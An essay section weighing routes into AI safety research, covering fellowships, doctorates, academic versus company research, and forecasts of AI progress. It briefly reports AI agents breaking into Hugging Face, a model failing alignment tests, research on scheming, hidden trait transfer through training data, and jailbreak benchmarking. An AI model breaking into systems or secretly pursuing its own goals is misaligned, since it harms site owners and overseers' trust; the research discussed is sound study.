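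Wehner advises people who can't get a safety post to take a job where they will grow quickly, such as at a large technology company or an AI start-up. This doesn't always lead back to safety. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by someone who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked full time as a software developer for about five years, taught themselves statistics and calculus in their spare time, and failed to move into the field. The former developer advises readers not to decide based on one story and to look for a survey of people who tried. Such a survey would need to include people who gave up, but programmes mostly survey their own alumni.

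### Fellowship programmes

Fellowships are now the main organised route into AI safety for people outside the field. In MATS, the largest, each fellow joins a stream led by one or more researchers, often from a frontier AI company or a safety nonprofit. The fellow and mentor plan a project together, and the fellow makes more of the decisions as it progresses. A research manager also helps. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes a further stage that accepts about 80 per cent of the fellows who apply and gives them funding and a mentor to continue their own research for 6 to 12 months.

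Anthropic's fellows work for four months and usually try to produce a paper. The company gives each about $15,000 a month for computing. It announced the program in 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. One group of fellows showed that a model can pass a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another model through training data that seems unrelated to the trait.

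The table gives the terms of four programmes, taken partly from Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The selection rates for LASR Labs (London) and Astra (Berkeley) come from a general estimate for programmes of this kind.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 5.7% in summer 2026 |
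| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in early 2026 | At most 1.6% in autumn 2025 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total, plus food and travel support | Perhaps 3–10% |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Perhaps 3–10% |

Pivotal's nine-week fellowship, which includes weekly mentor meetings, accepts about 3 per cent of applicants. OpenAI's fellowship is a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), so it has no alumni yet. People who lack the programming skills for these programmes can try ARENA, a free four-to-five-week bootcamp in London.

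MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026, when 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991, and a scoring system cut these to 804, whose applications went to mentors. Mentors ranked 189 applicants. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to a discussion under *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

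Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), yeedrag reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. Much of the general form could be reused for other fellowships, which reduces the time needed to apply to several.

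In an unsigned analysis of five rounds of applications, MATS (2026) reported that selection is noisy. The coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. Everything in the application together explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round. The weak prediction is partly expected, because mentors rated only people who had passed the screens, and those people differ less than applicants in general. Still, MATS probably rejects many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts, and a single rejection is weak evidence of someone's ability.

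### What alumni figures can show

MATS counts 631 alumni and reports that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, while 10 per cent have co-founded safety start-ups that are still active. Anthropic says that over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35 per cent later joined the company full time. In an advertisement at the start of 2026, it gave higher figures, saying that over 80 per cent produced papers and over 40 per cent received job offers. The measures differ slightly, since some papers are never published and some people turn offers down. The programme has also grown, and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

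These figures show that many fellows get safety jobs, and that a fellowship at a frontier company is partly a long job trial. They don't show how many fellows would have got such jobs without the programme. MATS chose about one applicant in 17 for summer 2026, so its fellows are strong candidates before they arrive. Many are also already committed to the field. When the organisers asked the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24 what they would otherwise have been doing, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor. If, for example, 75 of every 100 alumni now work in safety and 55 would have done so anyway, the programme moved 20 people into the field, though it may have made the other 55 better at the work.

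The 63 people on the waiting list in summer 2026 could be a better comparison group. They had also impressed at least one mentor, so their careers over the next few years would give a fair idea of what the 126 people who received offers would have done otherwise. No programme appears to have published such a comparison.

Surveys add detail, but the people who answer tend to be those who have done well. MATS received 123 replies to an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, and its analyst treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. Asked what had helped them, 32 alumni named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three all help other people notice and trust a researcher. A MATS place seems to be becoming something of a credential, although Wehner praises the field for not caring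 about credentials.

The percentage of alumni said to work in AI safety also depends partly on which jobs count as safety work. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, which 46 per cent of alumni answered, three people described their jobs as "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, which uses vast amounts of text. Some people in AI safety would think it useful to have safety-minded colleagues there, while others would object that the programme had trained people to advance AI capabilities.

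### Independent research and residencies

Wehner lists independent research as an alternative to a doctorate, but calls it very risky and says most people struggle with it. Independent researchers live on savings, part-time work or a grant, and usually have to find their own mentor. No one selects them at the start, so they face selection later, when they look for funding or a job.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes rmoehn's attempt to get into the field this way. In 2016 and 2017 rmoehn was a research student in Japan, wrote a paper on whether learning systems resist interruption, and spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. rmoehn then worked part-time and tried to program a known planning algorithm, hoping to impress one possible employer. In 2018 rmoehn applied to another organisation, Ought, and improved one of its programs as part of the application,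 but was rejected. rmoehn did not get paid for full-time work until the end of that year, more than two and a half years in, when Paul Christiano, an established researcher, funded a few months of it. rmoehn later left the field. There are many more organisations now, and someone equally persistent might get a fellowship in the first year.

Independent research seems to go better after a fellowship. MATS lists alumni who got grants for independent research from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and by then they had a project to show and someone who could give them a reference.

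Longer and better-paid placements have started to appear. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year and pays each of them $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months of research on their own agenda. Residents get office space, computing, a progress review about every 12 weeks, and advisers who comment on their work but do not manage it. MATS says that applicants need neither a PhD nor a long publication record, but residents need to be able to plan a year of research already. The program is too new to say much about what residents do next. Anthropic's residency, which lasts six weeks to six months, is for established technical leaders. Such residencies are therefore a poor substitute for the early years of a doctorate, but a better one for the later years or a postdoc.

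### Who would otherwise have the place

Wehner also gives an argument for the doctorate. A safety researcher who takes a doctoral place may displace someone with no interest in safety, so the field gains a researcher, whereas one who joins a safety organisation probably displaces another safety researcher.

Suppose Maya has offers for a job at a safety nonprofit and a doctoral place in an ordinary machine learning department. She would do 10 units of useful safety research a year in the job and 6 as a student, because classes and work for her supervisor would take up some of her time. Tom is next in line for the job and would do 8 units a year in it. Lena is next in line for the doctoral place and would study something unrelated to safety.

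| What happens | Maya | Tom | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya takes the job, and Tom leaves the field | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Maya takes the job, and Tom finds other safety work | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Maya takes the doctoral place, and Tom gets the job | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |

If Tom gives up on safety when he loses the job, Maya should take the doctoral place, even though she would contribute less herself as a student. If he finds other safety work worth more than 4 units a year, she should take the job. The answer depends heavily on what happens to people like Tom, and almost nobody has collected evidence on that. MATS reports that people who apply again do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they are more likely to get through the early screens. This suggests that at least some rejected applicants keep trying to work in safety.

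Wehner's argument also holds only if the nonprofit would hire Tom when Maya declines. An organisation with too few senior people to supervise newcomers might leave the post empty. If Tom would leave the field without the job, and there is an even chance that the nonprofit would hire nobody, Maya's two choices are equal at 10 units each. The chance that nobody is hired might well be higher for a senior post. It is close to zero for a fellowship, since there is a waiting list, and because selection is noisy, the person at the top of the list is probably nearly as good as the last person admitted.

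In a group known for safety research, such as the one at Berkeley, Lena, the next applicant in line, probably wants to work on safety too. If Lena would do 5 units a year there and nothing for safety elsewhere, Maya gives at least 15 units by taking the job and still gives 14 if she takes the doctoral place. The case for a doctorate is therefore strongest in departments where few people work on safety, but Gleave thinks students in those departments learn least about what matters for safety.

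The numbers cover one year and leave out what Maya learns. If the doctorate makes her a research lead and the job would not, a few years in that role could outweigh everything in the table. The reverse is also possible. Someone who expects very capable AI soon will give the later years less weight. Displacement is probably most useful for choosing between offers that otherwise look about equally good.

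### Replies to the case

Some of the strongest replies accept most of what Wehner says about universities but doubt that the alternatives are available. Wehner concedes that jobs at safety organisations and frontier companies are very competitive, and that a good doctoral programme is often easier to get into at first. A student who plans to skip the doctorate for MATS is relying on a place that 94 per cent of applicants did not get in summer 2026. Applying to five or six such programmes improves the odds, but by less than if the results were independent, because the same strong candidates apply to all of them.

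A fellowship may be too short to develop judgement, as one of Gleave's readers objected, but programmes now offer longer stages. In principle, a person could do 12 weeks as a MATS fellow, a 12-month extension and a 24-month residency. That comes to a little over three years, about as long as a short European doctorate, and is much better paid. But few people will complete all three stages, and each requires a new application, whereas a doctoral student normally has to get in only once.

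The reader who objected most strongly to Wehner's post called a PhD "the easiest research funding source available for someone who doesn't already have a PhD". This reader was advertising a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University, but the point seems right for most people, because few other funders will support someone with little research experience for three years or more. Wehner adds that several years of stable employment can solve a visa problem. MATS helps with visas, but Anthropic said in early 2026 that it could not sponsor them for its fellows.

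The same reader pointed out that doctoral students can do fellowships too. In winter 2023–24, MATS reported that 48 per cent of its fellows were studying for a degree, from bachelor's to doctorate. Some Pivotal alumni later started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere. Someone who gets into a decent programme and has no better option may do best to accept it, apply for fellowships while enrolled, and leave if one leads to a good job.

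Wehner thinks many more doctoral students should quit, and that they stay because quitting feels like failing or letting people down. Before he started his own doctorate, he promised himself that he would reconsider partway through. When the time came, he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed that his work would have much effect. He says the promise helped him leave.

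## The case for doing safety research at a university

Gleave and Wehner disagree about how well universities train researchers. Some academics argue separately that universities are a good place to do safety research, regardless of how well they train students. Academics do not answer to an AI company, they publish what they find, they teach, and governments can ask them for advice. Critics reply that academics have little computing power and no access to the newest models, and that many of their papers have no effect on the companies that build AI.

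### Independence

Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, appeals to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and did some of the research that made current AI possible. He argues that company safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the main aim of shipping the next model. He acknowledges that shareholders, profit and rivalry constrain the chief executives, but rejects their claim that they have to keep racing.

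A researcher outside the AI companies can study a question even if the answer would delay a product. But leaving a company doesn't slow the race by itself, so much depends on what people do next. Bengio wants them to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero, METR and Redwood have no shareholders, so the argument from independence favours nonprofits as much as universities.

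Universities may give researchers more independence from donors. Safety nonprofits depend on a small group of donors, many with ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and also Transformer's main funder), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A tenured professor who loses a grant after annoying a donor still has a job, though students and postdocs lack that protection. Universities also plan further ahead. Munger (2026), in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, contrasts companies that work towards the next quarter with Harvard, which has a 50-year plan for one of its campuses.

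### Publishing in the open

Phillip Isola, who runs an AI research group at MIT, wrote *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) as a list of reminders for his anxious doctoral students. He tells them that they arguably have more leverage over the future by working in public than in secret. Anyone can use a published finding, whereas a company that keeps a finding secret improves only its own models. Isola adds that AI models now use published research too, either by applying a student's method as a tool or by learning from the paper in training, though he admits that this makes it harder for the student to get credit.

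Whether public research has more influence than research inside a company depends on how often companies adopt it. Suppose a safety method invented inside a company has a 50 per cent chance of being adopted there and no chance elsewhere. If the same method came from a university and each of six companies had a 10 per cent chance of adopting it, 0.6 companies would adopt it on average, slightly more than the 0.5 for the in-house method. If each had a 5 per cent chance, the average would be only 0.3.

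Company researchers publish too, but less than they would at a university. A study of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades found that people who move to industry publish less and patent more (abstract in Education Research Report, *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent*, 2026). De Agostini's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, puts the fall in publications at about 65 per cent. De Agostini adds that what companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do, so the loss to safety research may be smaller.

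Companies influence which safety results get published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it suggests that the research companies publish gives a rosier picture than all the research they do.

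Academics haven't made full use of their freedom to study awkward subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from six American universities and five AI companies. By the end of the period studied, only the academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. But only 6 per cent of the academic papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, compared with 4 per cent of the company papers. One likely reason is that the companies hold the data on how people use these systems.

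### Teaching and advising governments

Chandar and Frazier work at Stanford and the University of Texas, and friends and colleagues of theirs have left for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower". People inside the companies use models months ahead of public ones, and the median researcher at OpenAI gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier fear that as professors and students leave universities, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

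A legislator who wants to require audits of AI models, for example, needs to know what an audit could detect. If everyone who knows works for a company that the law would cover, the legislator has to ask the companies or guess. An academic can answer without an employer's interest in the matter. (How much officials care whether that adviser has a doctorate is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

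Chandar and Frazier's description creates a problem for their argument, because people outside the companies do not see the newest systems either. A professor can explain how training works and which tests are unreliable, but may know little about what a company's internal agents did last month. Governments could learn about those agents by hiring people from the companies or by requiring disclosure. Isola thinks people who understand each part of the technology deeply will matter even if AI comes to understand it better, and that becoming an expert will take nearly as long as it used to. That is a good reason to keep training experts, though they need not all work at universities.

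Teaching is harder to replace. A professor who takes on one doctoral student a year for 20 years trains 20 researchers, and many more people take her courses. When professors leave, universities cancel courses and students lose chances to work with leading researchers, according to De Agostini. Most new AI PhDs go to companies too. 李 cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which shows that 70.7 per cent of them went into industry in 2022 and 20 per cent into academia, compared with about 41 per cent each in 2011. Someone who stays to teach safety is therefore probably training many of the people who will later work in the companies, and that might be the reason to stay.

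### How much of the research comes from universities

The table gives Strauss and colleagues' counts of papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Their definition of safety is broad and includes reliability and bias, and an AI model did part of the sorting. For the last two rows, they divided each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each one.

| | Six US universities | Five AI companies |
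|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 6,104 | 2,157 |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 795 | 383 |
| Safety and reliability papers, split by authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Citations per generative AI paper, split by authorship | 22 | 78 |

The universities produced about two-thirds of the safety papers, or 63 per cent after splitting credit by authorship. These figures cover only what 11 institutions published, so they leave out nonprofits, government institutes, all other universities and everything the companies kept private. Other universities presumably add a good deal, and ordinary academic groups probably wrote many of the 2026 conference papers that had no traceable link to a safety organisation.

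Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, and a paper about a model that millions of people use will attract them whatever its quality. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that universities produce most of the safety papers but the companies produce most of the influential ones.

### Computing power and access to models

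Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the computing in AI, according to Transformer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. These numbers may have improved since, but universities are unlikely to close a gap of that size. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the research institute Epoch AI identified none from academia.

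Four GPUs are enough for a lot of work on small models but too few to run the largest open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, and four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each would hold less than a third of that. Many groups shrink the model, rent more GPUs for a few days or choose a smaller model.

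More computing power seems to help a paper's reception, but not reliably. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers using more computing power got more citations, but found no strong correlation between computing power and whether the work was academic or industrial. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language processing conferences. Neither study is about safety in particular, but together they suggest that a good idea can make up for some lack of computing power.

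For safety research, lack of access may be the greater handicap. Companies have their users' conversations, safety incident reports, training data and unreleased models. Strauss and colleagues think it is nearly impossible for outsiders to check the companies' safety claims without access to these. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. Transformer adds that access varies inside the companies, and that some employees report having little more than academics do. Newcomers therefore have reason to ask which models a particular team can use.

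The handicap matters a great deal for some kinds of safety research and hardly at all for others.

| Kind of research | What it requires | Prospects at a university |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and proofs | Very little computing | Good |
| Finding ways around a released model's safeguards | Paid access, as any customer has | Good |
| Designing better tests of model behaviour | Paid access and some open-weight models | Good |
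| Methods for looking inside a model | Open-weight models | Good, but results may not carry over to larger models |
| New training methods, tried on small models | Open-weight models and a few GPUs | Fair, for the same reason |
| How deployed systems affect their users | Users' conversations and incident reports | Poor without a company's help |
| Testing a model before release | The unreleased model | Poor without an agreement |
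| Safety training for a frontier model | The company's own training system | Very poor |

Bengio said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) that his university group was using the leading open models for its safety work. He also warned that anyone can strip out the models' safety training. Academics who depend on these models need companies to keep releasing them, which Bengio thinks may become dangerous. If companies stopped, much of what is in the middle of the table would move towards the bottom.

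### What publication rewards

Academics have to publish, and publishing takes less time in AI than in biology. But people who expect very capable AI within a few years still find machine learning conferences slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Most academics avoid the delay by posting papers online before review, so they probably lose more time writing for reviewers than waiting for reviews.

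Academics also have to choose topics that will bring in money. Allen and Taufer, both professors, say that universities often treat grants as a sign of excellence, and that untenured staff may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they consider most important. Grants have also become harder to win. At the US National Science Foundation, the success rate for applications fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year, and the number of new grants fell by about a fifth. Professors who apply more often have less time for research and students.

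Writing for people outside the safety community has benefits too. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were busy. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they ignore the older literature. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the Oxford professor Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They feared that a close-knit group of worried people might over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had done. Reviewers from outside the group might miss this too, but they have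 less reason to want the result.

### Whether companies use the results

Direct preference optimisation is the best-known recent case of an academic method that spread through the industry. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. In the standard process, people compare two answers to the same question, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they would choose. The engineers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the chatbot to score well with the reward model, while a penalty keeps it close to its original version. This process is expensive and often unstable.

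In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which removed the reward model. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, π(y|x) for the same probability in the trained model, and β for the strength of the penalty. They used the fact that the best possible trained model satisfies

reward(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x),

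where c(x) depends on the question and not on the answer. People always compare two answers to the same question, so c(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Engineers can therefore train the chatbot on the comparisons directly, by minimising

−log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]),

where y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.

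The Stanford group tested its method on models of up to about 6 billion parameters, small even then. Meta used the method for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, after finding that it needed less computing than standard reinforcement learning and gave better results at large scale. OpenAI offered it to customers later that year. Two of the Stanford group's three main experiments relied on human comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published.

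Companies adopted the method because it saved them money and trouble. It trains a model to follow whatever preferences its trainers supply, which can make its answers safer or merely more pleasing. The case shows that a few academics can change how the largest companies train models, but it is weaker evidence about whether companies would adopt a method that made their models safer and cost them money.

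*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, is more plainly about safety. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and earlier tests often counted one as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The team wrote 313 harmful requests and scored each answer on how specific and convincing it was, as well as on whether the model refused. Many jailbreaks that other researchers had reported as highly effective produced useless answers, and those that best prevented refusals tended to make the model less capable. OpenAI used the benchmark in its safety report on the o1 model later in 2024 and in several subsequent reports. The work needed only models that anyone could use, and it gave companies a better way to measure how well jailbreaks work, which they already wanted to do.

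Defences against *adversarial examples* did much worse. Around 2014, researchers found that changing an image in ways people can't see could make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers at universities and companies spent years publishing defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on the same effect, which made a model look harder to attack than it was, and the three researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, although the inventors had tried to test each one against attacks designed to defeat it. There is little sign that companies ever used any of the broken defences.

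Publication incentives probably contributed to the problem. A new defence with good results was publishable, and reviewers did not have the weeks it takes to attack one properly. But Athalye, a student at MIT, and Wagner, a professor at Berkeley, also did much to expose the problem and published their findings. A company team would have had less reason to spend months on other people's defences.

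Three well-known cases cannot show how often companies use academic safety research, and nobody seems to have counted. Both successes solved a problem that companies already had, and engineers could try them in a few days. A student who wants companies to use a result could ask someone on a company safety team, before starting, whether they would use it if it worked.

### Professors who leave

Professors have been leaving for AI companies since at least the early 2000s. A study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups. In July 2026 The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors, including philosophers and physicists, at four companies. Observers quoted in De Agostini's summary thought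 the true number was higher.

Some of the professors who left for AI companies did safety-related work. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who had worked together on a widely used test of how trustworthy language models are, both went to Meta in July 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced the same month, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal in mathematics, that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who went to Google DeepMind to lead safety work, said she needed the data, computing and budget that frontier safety research requires.

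The best-paid 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Universities couldn't match such pay for many people, and Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) argues that they should not try, because science does best with a broad mix of researchers, including junior ones.

Professors could work at a company and bring what they learn back to their students, but 李 reports that about 70 per cent of those who move are still at companies five years later. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI companies not to return. He said that if he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to graduate students with little equipment. Joint posts have allowed professors to do both jobs, but academics who spoke to Fortune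 (2025) disagreed about whether these posts have become rarer.

A famous adviser may leave halfway through a student's doctorate, and the mathematicians Waldinger studied did worse when their departments lost good people. Applicants can ask a prospective adviser about plans for the next four years, and ask the department who would take over if the adviser left.

### Changing things from inside

Safety staff at companies have a good answer to Bengio because they can change the product. They can test a model before release, alter how the company trains it and argue against shipping it, without waiting for anyone to adopt a paper's findings. Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources. Alberto Romero writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that many of the worried staff stay because they believe the outcome would be worse without them.

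There is some evidence for their view. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. No academic could have run those tests on an unreleased model or acted on the results. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that shelving the model looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

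But staff have this influence only as long as the company listens. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He chose METR rather than a university. METR had recently published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. People who want both independence and a close view of frontier systems may find them more easily there, or at a government institute, than in a computer science department.

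### Money for academic safety research

Governments and donors put more money into safety research in 2025 and 2026, though the largest award went to a nonprofit, LawZero. Canada and Germany together gave it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. That is roughly ten times the £15 million that the UK's AI Security Institute offered in a grant round meant partly to attract traditional academics. A reader commenting on Transformer's article said the institute could fund only half the projects it wanted to. If so, good academic proposals went unfunded even as safety funding grew.

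Universities also receive private money, including some of Coefficient Giving's $205 million. In February 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Such grants can pay for a student whose department has no other money for the topic, which matters more now that American universities are cutting doctoral places.

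Public computing is growing slowly, and little of it is specifically for safety. The US government's pilot of a shared national AI resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The older system that gives American academics time on shared supercomputers has funding only until 2027. Researchers at the leading research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these national resources between 2014 and 2023. A student at another university can apply, and small requests get quick approval, but it helps to check whether anyone in the department has done so before accepting a place.

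## How forecasts of AI progress change the decision

The main benefit of a doctorate comes after it ends, when the graduate should do better research than they would have without it. Very capable AI could cut those years short or make the training less useful. People who apply in the winter of 2026–27 would start the following autumn and finish between about 2030 and 2033. Serious forecasts of when AI will do most human knowledge work range from 2027 to 2050.

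### Why a median date is not a deadline

A forecaster whose median date for advanced AI is 2034 thinks it is as likely to arrive after that year as before it. On that forecast, someone who finishes a doctorate in 2032 has an even chance of having more than two years to use it, possibly decades more. Some people mistakenly treat the median as a deadline and conclude that they would have only two years.

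In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, used forecasts from the site Metaculus. Its users' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was July 2027, but they gave only a 7 per cent chance that it would arrive that year. They gave a 9 per cent chance that AGI had already arrived under the question's definition, 41 per cent that it would arrive after January 2029, and 11 per cent that it would not arrive before 2050.

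Lawsen treated a doctorate as a six-year delay and assumed, for the sake of argument, that work done after AGI is worthless. Excluding the 9 per cent of cases in which AGI had already arrived leaves 91 in 100, and in 41 of those it would still not have arrived six years later. The delayed career therefore kept 41/91, or 45 per cent, of its value. A doctorate would make up for the delay if it made the graduate's later work about 2.2 times as valuable, even though the median date for AGI would pass well before graduation.

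Those forecasts are now out of date. The calculation also slightly undervalued the doctorate, because it counted the chance that a graduate would have any time left before AGI but not how much. Suppose someone would work until 2050, and the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant between the dates above. They could expect about 9.2 years of work before AGI if they started at once, and about 5.3 if they started six years later. That is 57 per cent as many, so the doctorate would have to make each later year only about 1.75 times as valuable to make up for the delay. This multiple is lower than the earlier calculation implied because, under the forecast, AGI would often take much longer if it had not arrived by 2029.

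Lawsen did not take the Metaculus figures at face value, and thought people should spread their own estimates more widely than the forecasters did.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters have changed their minds a good deal since 2023 but still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May poll of AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The blogger Scott Alexander listed his odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave his to Wiblin in August.

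*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a November interview with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Earlier that month, the group had brought its forecast dates forward sharply, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explained in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Forecaster | Event | Median |
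|---|---|---|
| Panel of AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world, or at least to double the pace of scientific progress | 2038 |
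| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Part of the disagreement arises because forecasters define the event differently. The panel's definition is strict, and the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance that the event would happen this century, so the true median date is some years later than 2050. But forecasts also differ for the same event. Erdil thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years that AI starts improving itself so fast, on a fixed supply of chips, that a decade of progress takes months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

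These forecasts are all broad. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but Ord (2026) used him in *Broad Timelines* as an example of a wide distribution. In March, Kokotajlo put a 28 per cent chance on transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after and 24 per cent on 2037 or later.

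The track record of AI forecasts supports earlier dates than the panel's. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. So had Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic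 output by now, and the panel's question is closer to those economic forecasts than to a mathematics test.

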